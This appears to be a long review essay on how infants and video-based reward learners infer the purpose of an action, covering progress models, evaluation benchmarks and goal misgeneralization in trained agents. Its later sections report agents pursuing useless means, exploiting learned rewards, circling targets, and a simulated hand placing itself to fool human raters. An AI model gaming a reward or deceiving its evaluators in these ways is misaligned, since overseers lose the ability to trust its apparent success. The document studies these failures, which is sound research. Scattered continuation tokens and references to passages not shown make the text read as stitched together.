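A viewer who sees two acts in a row still has to work out whether the person did the first in order to do the second. Infants start doing this at around a year old. Psychologists test them by showing the same event until they lose interest, then changing one thing and measuring how long they look. A longer look suggests that the change mattered to them.

Woodward and Sommerville (2000), in *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Interpret Action in Context*, used an action with no obvious purpose, touching the lid of a box. Some infants first watched a person touch the lid and then grasp a toy inside the box. When these infants later saw the person only touch the lid, they took the touch to be aimed at the toy. In a second experiment, the touch still came before the grasp but no longer helped to bring it about, and infants did not treat the touch as a means to the toy.

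The same rule makes sense for cooking videos. A cook who chops an onion and then answers the phone didn't chop it in order to answer the phone, even if a hundred clips show the two in that order. But the infants could apply the rule only because they had seen the whole sequence, ending with the toy. If a clip stopped at the lid, they would have nothing later to connect the lid with.

Younger infants often attend to the means of an action rather than its end. *Shifting goals* (2015) summarises a study by Sommerville and Woodward (2005) in which ten-month-olds watched someone pull a cloth to get a toy resting on it. Infants who were good at pulling the cloth to get the toy themselves paid more attention to the connection between the person and the toy, while those who were less good at it paid more attention to the connection between the person and the cloth.

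Skilled infants might just be more advanced, so a later experiment trained ten-month-olds to pull in a toy with a cane. Afterwards, they looked longer when someone went for a new toy than when the person used a new cane. Infants who had only watched someone use a cane showed no consistent pattern, so at that age, using a cane helped more than watching someone use one.

It is less certain that the skilled infants understood what they were doing. *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* (2014) suggests that an infant may pull a cloth automatically, notice that the toy has moved and then grab it. In that study, infants really understood how to use a rake only after about 18 months of age. This criticism weakens the link between skill and understanding in the cloth study, but it doesn't affect the result with the box, where the infants only watched.

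### How far ahead a movement points

Becchio (2008), in *The case of Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, tested whether social purposes affect movement. Thirteen people reached for an object and either passed it to another person or put it on a base, and they moved differently in the two cases. However, passing and putting down are different acts, whereas Jekyll and Hyde both go on to make the same cut and differ only in what they want from it.

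An experiment by Sartori and colleagues (2011), which Ansuini and colleagues also describe, came closer to testing whether observers can recognize a wider purpose. People grasped an object to cooperate with a partner, to compete against an opponent, or on their own at a natural or fast speed. Observers could tell cooperative, competitive and solitary movements apart, even when they saw only the arm. As in Cavallo's first experiment, the researchers had picked clips typical of each purpose.

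Competing with someone affects how a person moves throughout the contest. A distant purpose can show in a single movement if it changes how the person carries out that step, as it might for the trainee with the knife. But many purposes don't change the step. For example, a cook whose guest arrives tomorrow has no reason to hold the knife differently from one who will eat alone.

To test whether a movement can reveal such a purpose, researchers would have to film people doing the same thing, and then the same next act, for different reasons. None of these experiments varied the reason for a whole activity in this way. In the clips of Rutkowska and colleagues, the reach took about 1.1 seconds and the whole action about 3, so observers failed to guess a purpose that was achieved less than two seconds after the reach.

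## How reward learners choose a goal for a clip

In those experiments, the researchers named two purposes in advance, and the observers chose between them. Developers of a video reward learner have clips but no such list, so they need a rule for assigning a purpose to each clip.

Most systems that learn rewards from video don't use inverse reinforcement learning. Many are progress models, which score how far a task has advanced instead of explaining the person's behaviour, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Such a score needs a finishing point, which developers have taken from the clip's last frame, a label or caption, the running time, or a user's instruction.

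### The last frame

A system called VIP (Value-Implicit Pre-training) needs no labels. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained it on about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. Each clip has 10 to 150 frames.

Training starts by picking a stretch of video and treating its last frame as the goal. Every other frame in the stretch gets a reward of −1 and the goal frame gets 0, so the best a person could do under this reward is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. The value of a frame is then minus the number of steps left, with later steps discounted. For a frame K steps before the goal it is

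V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹)

VIP uses γ = 0.98, so a frame 10 steps before the goal has a value of about −9.1, and one 100 steps before it has a value of about −43.4.

A neural network converts each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the network so that the distance between the embeddings of a frame and the goal approximates the discounted number of steps between them. Two images have embeddings that are close together if people in the videos get quickly from one to the other.

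To use VIP, someone gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as a photo of a closed drawer. The robot's reward for each move is the amount by which its camera image gets closer to that picture:

R = distance(before, goal) − distance(after, goal)

If a push reduces the image's distance from 20 to 18, the reward is 2, and pulling the drawer back out gives a reward of −2. Ma and colleagues relate this formula to potential-based shaping.

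During training, the goal is usually a frame that comes before the end of the clip. Any part of a video is also a video, so the program samples a start frame and an end frame within the clip and treats the end frame as the goal. A clip of 150 frames contains 11,175 such stretches, and only 149 of them end on the clip's last frame. If the clip shows someone opening a drawer, many of the goals therefore show the drawer only partway open.

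VIP also treats whatever comes last in a clip as the person's goal. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the distances to the goal are exactly right, they shrink at every step of an optimal path. The researchers expect something similar in practice because they regard human videos as near-optimal for reaching goals. That is plausible for someone pulling a drawer open. But for the cook who chops an onion and then answers the phone, VIP would treat answering the phone as the goal of the chopping.

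VIP's reward was a clear advance in robot training in 2022. In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, each filmed from three angles, a planner using this reward solved about 30% of the tasks, and about 44% with more computation. With rewards from other image models, extra computation often made the planner worse, because it found movements that scored well without completing the task. A real robot arm trained with VIP's reward and about 20 demonstrations per task closed a drawer in all ten attempts and folded a towel in nine of ten.

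### Labels and captions

A label might seem a better guide than the last frame, since somebody has watched the clip and written down what happens in it.

In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) used labels to train DVD, a classifier that scores how likely two videos are to show the same task. The human videos come from Something-Something, a collection of 220,837 videos labeled with 174 basic actions, such as "Closing something" or "Pushing something left to right". In training, two videos count as the same task only if they have the same label. Chen and colleagues included some robot videos so that the classifier would also match a human hand with a robot gripper.

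A user sets a task by supplying one video of a person doing it. The robot predicts what its camera would show after each of many possible sequences of movements, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video gets the highest score. When the training data included human videos of six kinds of action, a real robot closed a toy kitchen door in 13 of 20 attempts and moved a tissue box to the left, a task missing from its training data, in 14 of 20. When trained on robot videos alone, it closed the door in at most 5 attempts and moved the box in at most 8.

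DVD can distinguish between purposes only if they are labeled differently. Closing a drawer to tidy up and closing it to hide a present count as the same task. Opening a drawer to get a spoon and picking a spoon up off the counter would probably count as different tasks, though the person wants a spoon both times.

Captions are more specific than classes. In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained a system on Ego4D, whose recordings contain many short clips, each with a sentence written by an annotator. Part of the system takes a clip's first frame, a later frame and a sentence, and scores whether getting from the first frame to the later one completes what the sentence describes. Training makes the score rise as the clip goes on, and makes it higher for the clip's own sentence than for a mismatched one. For "putting the apple on the plate", the score should be low while the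 apple is in the person's hand and high once it is on the plate. The sentence doesn't include the person's reason for putting it there, which could be to serve a child's lunch or to set up a still life.

Nair and colleagues call these captions descriptions of the task in one place and descriptions of the person's behaviour in another. The difference hardly matters for their purposes, because they used R3M to process a robot's camera images and left its use as a reward to later work. Without the captions, average success on 12 simulated tasks fell from 62.4% to 53.2%.

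*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) produces rewards by combining VIP's distances with captions from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of kitchen recordings divided into 90,000 segments with some 20,000 different captions. Training moves each caption's embedding towards the embedding of its segment's last frame and away from those of other segments' last frames. A user can then state the goal as a picture or a sentence, and the robot's reward depends on how similar its camera image is to that picture or sentence.

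This works only if the caption describes the outcome in the last frame, which Ma and colleagues assume. That assumption is reasonable for "open drawer" but less so for "stir soup", because the soup looks much the same before and after stirring.

LIV also differs from VIP in that its training stretches always end at the last frame of the segment, so a half-open drawer becomes a goal only if the segment stops there. This removes the most arbitrary goals, but segments still average only about 220 frames. If an annotator has split cooking dinner into "peel onion", "dice onion" and "wash board", LIV learns three separate goals, and nothing in its training connects them to dinner.

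### Elapsed time

Some learners get their finishing point from the order of the frames. To train Rank2Reward, Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, take two frames from the same video and have a network predict which one came later. The network gives each frame a number u, and the predicted probability that frame i comes after frame j is

P(i after j) = exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j)))

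Training raises u for late frames and lowers it for early ones. A robot then gets more reward for reaching situations that look like the later part of the video.

Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the people or robots in the videos act optimally and that every moment brings them closer to the goal. Formally, the true reward is positive at every step. This is a fair description of most of their experiments, where the videos demonstrate one complete task, such as opening a drawer or sweeping objects off a table. A real robot learned each of these tasks in under two hours of practice.

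The ranking is unreliable for images unlike any in the videos. In a simple maze, it gave high scores to places that appeared in no demonstration. The reward therefore needs a second part, a classifier that separates the robot's images from those in the demonstrations and lowers the reward in such places.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on 27,000 segments from Ego4D, which average eight seconds. They used the last frame of each segment as the goal, as VIP does, and trained the network to order the earlier frames by their progress toward it. In four randomly chosen examples, the score generally rose when the goal was the segment's own last frame, but not when it was one from another segment. They present no robot trained with this version, so the examples show only that the network has learned which frames belong together and in what order.

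Other progress models learn to predict the fraction of the video that has passed. In the twelve-second onion clip, the frame at three seconds would be labeled 25% and the last frame 100%. If the cook stops chopping after nine seconds and spends the rest of the clip looking for a bowl, the label still rises from 75% to 100%, although no more onion gets chopped.

Wang and colleagues warn that labels based on time can reflect elapsed time rather than real progress. They train on 3,156 robot recordings in which annotators marked the stages of the task and any mistakes, such as dropping an object. The target score rises through each stage and falls during a mistake. Without such annotations, developers can play videos backwards so that the model also learns from falling scores. Wang and colleagues point out that reversed videos can show physically impossible sequences and may not resemble real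 mistakes.

These corrections make the score a better measure of progress through the recording, but they don't change where the recording ends. If the soup takes 40 minutes to make and the clip starts five minutes in, the twelve seconds of chopping take the cook from 12.5% to 13% of the way to a finished soup. A model trained on the clip alone learns that the chopping takes the cook from 0% to 100%.

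### An instruction from outside

Newer reward models mostly get the goal in words. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods, many of them built on vision-language models. The input is typically a video of a robot and an instruction such as "put the books back". Depending on the model, the output is a judgment of whether the robot has finished, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much time or reward is still to come. Some models output several of these at once.

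RoboReward grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Robometer estimates progress at each frame, along with success and a preference between two attempts. Other methods use a general-purpose model without further training. GVL shows such a model the frames in shuffled order and asks how complete the task is in each, so that the model can't just raise its estimate with every frame.

In robot recordings, the instruction is usually a real goal, because somebody set the task before the robot or its operator started moving. Several of these models also train on human video, where an annotator typically wrote the sentence after watching the person. The model receives both kinds of sentence in the same form, even though the annotator's sentence describes what the annotator saw rather than what somebody wanted done.

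Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, to find out what the scores follow. It contains 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks, including naturally occurring failures. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that can rise or fall. Liang and colleagues then compared 27 evaluators with this reference.

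The best evaluators judge finished attempts well. When several robots had tried the same task, the attempt with the highest final score from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Of the attempts in the top tenth by Robometer's final score, all were fully successful, compared with 47% in a random selection.

Scores during an attempt are much less reliable. The next table compares some of the evaluators with a "clock" that only counts seconds, without using the video. A fall is a one-second interval in which the reference score went down, and falls make up about a tenth of all intervals in which it changed.

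| Evaluator | Correlation with elapsed time on successful attempts | Falls it detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0% | None predicted |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the whole video | 0.93 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |

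The first column is a common measure of quality for progress models, and the clock gets a perfect score on it. Every evaluator in the table missed more than half of the falls. GPT-6.1 Sol did somewhat better when it compared two neighbouring frames at a time. It detected 36% of the falls that way, but only a third of the falls it predicted were real.

On 131 attempts the robot either lost progress at some point or never finished, so elapsed time was not a reliable measure of progress. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the state of the task on most of these attempts. The difference was usually small, and the typical gap between the two correlations was no more than 0.05 for any evaluator. In one attempt at putting books back, the robot knocked the whole shelf over. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this attempt.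 Five scores dropped to nearly zero, but two ended higher than they had been before the shelf fell.

The evaluators also have trouble judging whether a video matches the instruction. The reference score fell 54 times after a robot put something in the wrong place. General-purpose models that compared neighbouring frames detected 4% to 35% of these falls, and those given the whole video detected at most 6%. In one video, the robot dropped a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full completion. Putting an object in a basket is usually progress, so an evaluator that has learned what progress tends to look like will reward it even when the basket is wrong.

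In one test that bears directly on means and ends, Liang and colleagues took moments when a robot had finished one part of a task but not the whole. They asked for two scores, one for an instruction that covered only that part and one for the full instruction. The score for the finished part should be higher. The general-purpose models, given the whole video, scored it higher in 68% to 90% of 322 comparisons. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a specialised evaluator, did so in only 29% to 38%. Robo-Dopamine's scores depend on what is happening in the video, but not much on whether the instruction covers one step or the whole task.

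In 22 of the videos, the camera didn't show the task at all. Six of the seven general-purpose models, asked to choose between progress and regress for each pair of frames, reported progress more than half the time. Neither these models nor the other evaluators could answer "can't tell", an option that someone judging a short clip of a long activity often needs.

The benchmark uses only robot videos, and every evaluator receives the goal in advance. It therefore measures how well a model scores a video against a stated goal, which is easier than working out the goal from a clip of a person.

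### When the user names the goal

The designers of these systems have a good reply to much of this, which also applied to the robot and the microwave. When the system is in use, a person names the goal and has a purpose for it, so the system only needs to recognise when a drawer is opening further.

| System | Goal during training | Goal in use |
|---|---|---|
| VIP | Last frame of any stretch of video | Picture from the user |
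| DVD | Label that two videos share | Video from the user |
| LIV | Last frame of a segment and its caption | Picture or sentence from the user |
| Rank2Reward | Later part of the same video | Task that the user had demonstrated |
| Recent models in the survey by Liang and colleagues | Usually an instruction or a caption | Usually a sentence from the user |

VIP's training formula contains a term, p(g), for how often each goal g occurs, and the program fills it in by sampling frames. VIP therefore learns how far apart pictures are, but not which of them people would like to bring about. That is enough for a robot that acts on request, because the user names the goal. Treating a half-open drawer as a goal is even an advantage in this case, since a user may want a drawer half open.

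The reply works only if the user names the goal they care about and the score measures it. RRM-Bench-1K gives some reason to doubt the second condition, at least for scores during a task. The first can fail too. Liang and colleagues note that an instruction rarely includes the constraints that make the result correct. A cook who says "chop the onion" wants pieces that suit the soup, and doesn't want the robot to use the onion set aside for tomorrow. A helper who knew what each onion was for could work this out, but a system that has only learned to recognise chopped onion could not.

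A goal video can be as ambiguous as the clips in the training data. A user who gives DVD a video of someone closing a drawer may want the drawer closed, or may only want its contents hidden. If the drawer is stuck, a robot that knew the user wanted the contents hidden could cover them with a cloth.

The reply no longer applies when nobody names a goal. Suppose a company wants a household assistant to learn from recordings what a family wants, and then to help without being asked. Its developers still have to supply a goal for each clip, but with no user to name one, they have only the final frame, the caption and the running time. For the onion clip, all three lead to roughly the same conclusion, that the family wants diced onion.

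The problem gets worse when the assistant learns from several clips. One clip ends with diced onion on the board, and another, from ten minutes later, ends with the board empty. These endings are compatible as steps towards dinner, but they conflict if the learner treats each as something the family wants for its own sake. And if the first clip had ended ten seconds later, with the onion already in the pot, the learner would have inferred a different goal, even though the family wanted the same thing throughout. A more accurate progress score wouldn't fix this, because it would only measure more precisely how close the family is to having diced onion.

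## What trained agents do when a step becomes the goal

An assistant that has learned from its clips that the family wants diced onion might dice one onion and stop, which would do little harm, or it might keep dicing after dinner. The best evidence on what trained agents do in this situation comes from simple computer games, where researchers know exactly what earns points and can watch the agent after a step stops being useful.

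### Shields without monsters

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, built a game called Monster Gridworld. An agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns no points. The best strategy is to collect mainly shields while monsters remain, and mainly apples once the monsters are gone.

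The researchers trained ten agents on 25-step games, ten on 100-step games and ten on 200-step games. They dropped the best and worst agent from each group and tested each of the other eight on 100 games of 200 steps. The agents trained on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step games, because they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. The agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games. With no monsters left, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random.

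There are almost always monsters on the grid during the first 25 steps, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" lead to nearly the same moves and scores. Training on short games therefore does little to favor one goal over the other. In longer games, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and ended up in a situation they had rarely encountered before.

The agents were still good at the game, and collected the useless shields efficiently. Shah and colleagues use the term **goal misgeneralization** for cases where an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and doesn't imply that the agent has anything like a wish for shields. The effect was only partial, as the agents trained on short games still ate apples, but fewer than they could have.

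This is the closest experimental parallel to learning from short clips, because the main change between training and testing was the length of the game, while the rules and objects stayed the same. A 25-step game, like a clip that ends with the diced onion on the board, stops before showing what the step was for. As in the argument about 99 boring days, the wrong goal does nearly as well as the right one throughout training.

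Shah and colleagues point out that even the short games contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since the agents ate some apples, got points for them, and never got a point for a shield. A system that learns from clips lacks this advantage, since the onion clip contains no soup and no points.

### More keys than chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. Keys earned nothing by themselves, so they were only a means to open chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

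In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys had no chest to open. The game shows the keys the agent holds in a corner of the screen, and sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures while a chest stayed shut. Langosco and colleagues report observing the hoarding but did not count the surplus keys.

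Collecting as many keys as possible is a good strategy when there are plenty of chests. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, each key opens one chest, so the agent can open at most three. An agent trained only on mazes like this has never held a key it couldn't use. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the first three keys still open one chest each, but the other seven are useless.

### Why the means is easier to learn

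Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or when it comes up more often. Both conditions apply to keys. "Get keys" is a simpler rule than "get keys until you have enough for the remaining chests", and an untrained agent that wanders will find a key more often than it finds a key and then a chest.

The way such agents learn also moves encouragement from the end to the means. Many of them, including this one, consist of two parts: an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. In simplified form, training makes a move more likely if the following number is positive:

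δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the move, V(s) is the critic's prediction before the move, and V(s′) is its prediction afterward. Suppose one chest is left, worth 1, and the agent usually reaches it about 20 steps after picking up a key. With the discount that Langosco and colleagues used, 0.999, the critic's prediction when the agent picks up the key is 0.999²⁰, or 0.98. If the prediction was 0.5 beforehand, because the agent doesn't always find a key, then δ = 0 + 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48. When the agent opens the chest, the critic already predicts a reward of nearly 1, so δ is about 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Once the critic has learned to predict the chest, the agent gets nearly all the encouragement when it picks up the key.

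This helps in the training mazes, because without it an agent would struggle to learn any task with a long wait before the reward. It causes problems only when the critic keeps predicting a reward for keys that no longer lead to one.

The critic can't fully explain this behavior, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic predicted the most reward for positions just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned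 to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

### Adding cases that tell the goals apart

Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so the examples don't show how common it is. The failure can also be easy to prevent. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

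Slightly varying the reward's location isn't always enough to stop an agent from relying on that location. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many such cases an agent needs in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They built their own version of Keys and Chests, in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests and a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels had more keys than chests. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for 1% of the levels to have the cheese elsewhere.

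They also proved that rare cases may not help. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that fails completely on those levels loses at most 0.01 from its average score. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the agent can still have the wrong goal.

Their remedy is to look for the levels where the agent does badly compared with what was possible. They call the difference regret:

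regret = best possible score on the level − the agent's score

On a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that collects every key first might run out of time after opening one chest, which gives it a regret of 3 − 1 = 2. On a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the same agent opens three chests, the most that three keys allow, so its regret is 0. A program that chooses high-regret levels will therefore give this agent a lot of practice with surplus keys, even if nobody has specified that keys are the problem.

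When the program could calculate the best possible score exactly, the most advanced version of this method worked in every game tested. It prevented the failure even when the goals could be told apart in only one level in 100,000, the smallest nonzero share tested.

The best possible score is usually unknown, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried substituting the highest score the agent had ever reached on that level. With this substitute, the same advanced method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. If the agent has never opened more than one chest on a level, its estimated regret there is 1 − 1 = 0, and the program drops the level the agent most needs.

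Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give some reason to doubt that developers can train an agent on the step first and correct it later by training on the real goal. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained 96 of them again on a second object. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first.

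The preferences from the first stage lasted through the second, even for colours and shapes that the second object didn't have. When the two objects had a feature in common, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object. None of these objects was a means to another, so the experiment bears only indirectly on chopping and soup. But it suggests that an agent could keep some preference for diced onion after its developers started rewarding it for dinner.

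### A key that opens nothing

Language models can be drawn to a useless means without any training on the game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through a grid drawn in text characters. They told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible and explained that a key opens locked doors.

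When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves were mistakes, but three quarters of those mistakes took it closer to the key, compared with about half expected by chance. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67% of the time, though this didn't lengthen its route if it then carried on to the goal.

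Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't always override this. The researchers' instructions may have contributed, since even for grids with no door they stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. The researchers tested only one model, with its reasoning set to low effort. A stronger model with more time to think might well ignore the key.

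### When the reward is on the wrong thing

In the games with shields, keys and coins, the reward was correct, but the agents learned to pursue shields and keys even though no agent ever earned points for them. A system that learns from video has to guess the reward before any agent can train on it, and the guess may be wrong. If it guesses that the family wants diced onion, an agent that never stops dicing has learned what its training rewarded.

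The remedies above don't work in this case because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in the situations that distinguish the goals. If the reward were for diced onion, regret would be highest in the kitchens where the agent failed to dice, and training in those kitchens would only make it better at dicing.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage a small reward on a means can do. Its example has three states, which we can place in a kitchen. Most of the time no meal is due, and the agent gains and loses nothing. At each step there is a 1% chance that it becomes time to cook. The agent then chops onions, losing 1 point a step, and can either keep chopping or serve the meal. Serving earns 100 points, and the kitchen goes back to waiting.

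Now suppose that a reward learner gets everything right except that it gives chopping 5 points instead of −1.

| What the agent does | True average reward per step | Average under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Serves every meal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Starts chopping and never stops | −1 | 5 |

An agent trained on the learned reward chops forever, which is the worst thing it could do under the true reward. A smaller error would also make it chop forever. With these numbers, any reward for chopping above 0.99, about a hundredth of the meal's value, is enough.

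Marklund and colleagues attribute the damage in the example to a valuable end that can't happen often and a means that can continue indefinitely. Many household tasks have both features. A family eats only so many dinners, for example, but an agent can keep chopping onions. Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem by rewarding the chopping only once, but a reward learner that simply assigns value to chopping doesn't do this.

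They also explain how a learner could come to make this mistake when people compare pairs of clips and say which they prefer. A common method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people may also take into account what is likely to happen next, so that they judge each clip by

rewards within the clip + value of the situation at the end

Someone may prefer a clip that ends with diced onion because it means soup is coming. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and the learner has unlimited data that links all the situations, the learned reward for each situation equals its value, up to an added constant. The learner therefore treats diced onion as rewarding in itself, although the person preferred it because it leads to soup. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the situation's actual reward and its value.

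Something like this has happened in practice. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without access to the score. They used a human player's demonstrations and a reward function learned from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program compared the clips using the game's real score. When people compared the clips, the researchers told them to judge only the outcome they could see.

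In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the learned reward function gave it credit for being close to success. In *Private Eye*, the agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching him.

Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. Marklund and colleagues mention a racing boat that went in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets that were meant to guide it along the course. They also mention a simulated bicycle that earned reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it. Circling would earn no net reward under VIP, which subtracts as much for moving away as it adds for moving closer.

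### The missing robot case

Nobody seems to have documented the most direct kind of evidence, which would be a robot that learned its reward from video of people and then got stuck on a pointless step.

In the nearest case, trained robots used the wrong object rather than treating a step as the goal. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots trained in simulation to maximise scores from Robometer, one of the reward models that Liang and colleagues tested. On a drawer task and a stacking task, the robots became more likely to use an object that the instruction hadn't named, because Robometer gave them some credit for moving it. After the researchers changed the scoring to remove that credit, the robots in one stacking set-up stopped stacking the wrong object, and their success rate rose from 19% to 82%. But the instruction named the goal, so nobody had to infer it from a clip.

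*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an older experiment in which people watched clips of a simulated hand and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The people knew what they wanted, but the camera angle misled them.

The lack of a robot case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. In most experiments with rewards learned from video, someone gives the robot a task and the attempt ends soon afterwards, so a robot that has closed a drawer has no chance to keep opening and closing it. To find out whether it would, researchers would have to let a robot choose its own tasks using a reward learned from clips, and run it for longer than the clips lasted.

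## Whether more context reveals the purpose

A viewer who wanted to know what the onion was for would probably ask to see more of the recording. The cook might have read a soup recipe a minute earlier or put the pieces into a pot a minute later. Three recent benchmarks test whether more footage, or other information about the situation, helps people and models infer what someone is trying to do.

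Such a test needs a correct answer for every clip, and the footage alone doesn't provide one. For *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026), annotators watched the videos and wrote down each person's goals. For *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the goals from a text description of what the person did afterwards. For WAGIBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), paid participants acted out goals set in advance.

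| Benchmark | Source of the correct goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EgoIntent | Annotators who watched the video | Make instant noodles (person grasps a noodle packet) |
| EgoToM | Language model that read what the person did later | Collect and organize bundles of wheat |
| WAGIBench | Script written before the recording | Search whether an item is recyclable (person sorts recycling) |

The people in the EgoIntent and EgoToM videos were going about everyday activities, but nobody asked them what they wanted. A model therefore scores well on these benchmarks if it agrees with another viewer, or with a language model that has read what happens later. In WAGIBench, the researchers know every goal because they made it up, but the people on camera may not have cared about a goal such as recycling.

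### One level above the action

Pan and colleagues cut 32 recordings from Ego4D into 3,014 steps, none longer than 10 seconds. The recordings show cooking, repairs, gardening, laundry and other practical work. Each clip stops just before the step's result becomes visible, so a viewer has to anticipate it.

Annotators gave every step three labels. The "what" is the person's immediate goal, the "why" is the step's role in the wider procedure, and the "next" is the action that follows. For example, when someone puts a folded towel on a bed, the "what" is placing the towel there, the "why" is organizing laundry, and the "next" is straightening the towel.

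The instructions ask the models for a "why" only one level above the "what", meaning a near-term subgoal, and warn against inferring a broad goal from the scene or the objects in it. For the onion clip, a good answer would be something like "prepare the vegetables". "Make soup" might be acceptable, but "cook for tomorrow's guest" would not.

Three people and the models answered questions about the same 320 steps. A language model compared each answer with the annotators' label and scored it from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with those of human raters.

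| Question | People's score | Best model's score | Cases people found answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 78.3 | 59.7 | 91.6% |
| Why | 73.1 | 56.2 | 84.9% |
| Next | 60.8 | 45.5 | 70.8% |
| Average | 70.7 | 53.8 | |

Of the 15 models Pan and colleagues tested, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo did best. They tested none from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the gap between people and the strongest current models could be smaller than the one they measured.

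People thought they could answer "why" about 85% of the time from these short clips, and 80% of the time when the step lasted less than a second. Pan and colleagues had reviewers check that the visible part of each clip supported both the "what" and the "why", so a purpose that showed only elsewhere in the recording should have failed. The 85% therefore applies to purposes that annotators had already judged to be visible, and doesn't measure how often a purpose is visible in ordinary footage.

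The check also affects any test of longer context on this benchmark, because earlier footage can add less if the clip alone already supports the correct answer.

### Sixteen frames for everything

To test whether earlier context helps, Pan and colleagues used 640 steps and gave four models the step alone, the step with the preceding 5 or 15 seconds, or the step with the one before it. All four models had their highest average score with the step alone.

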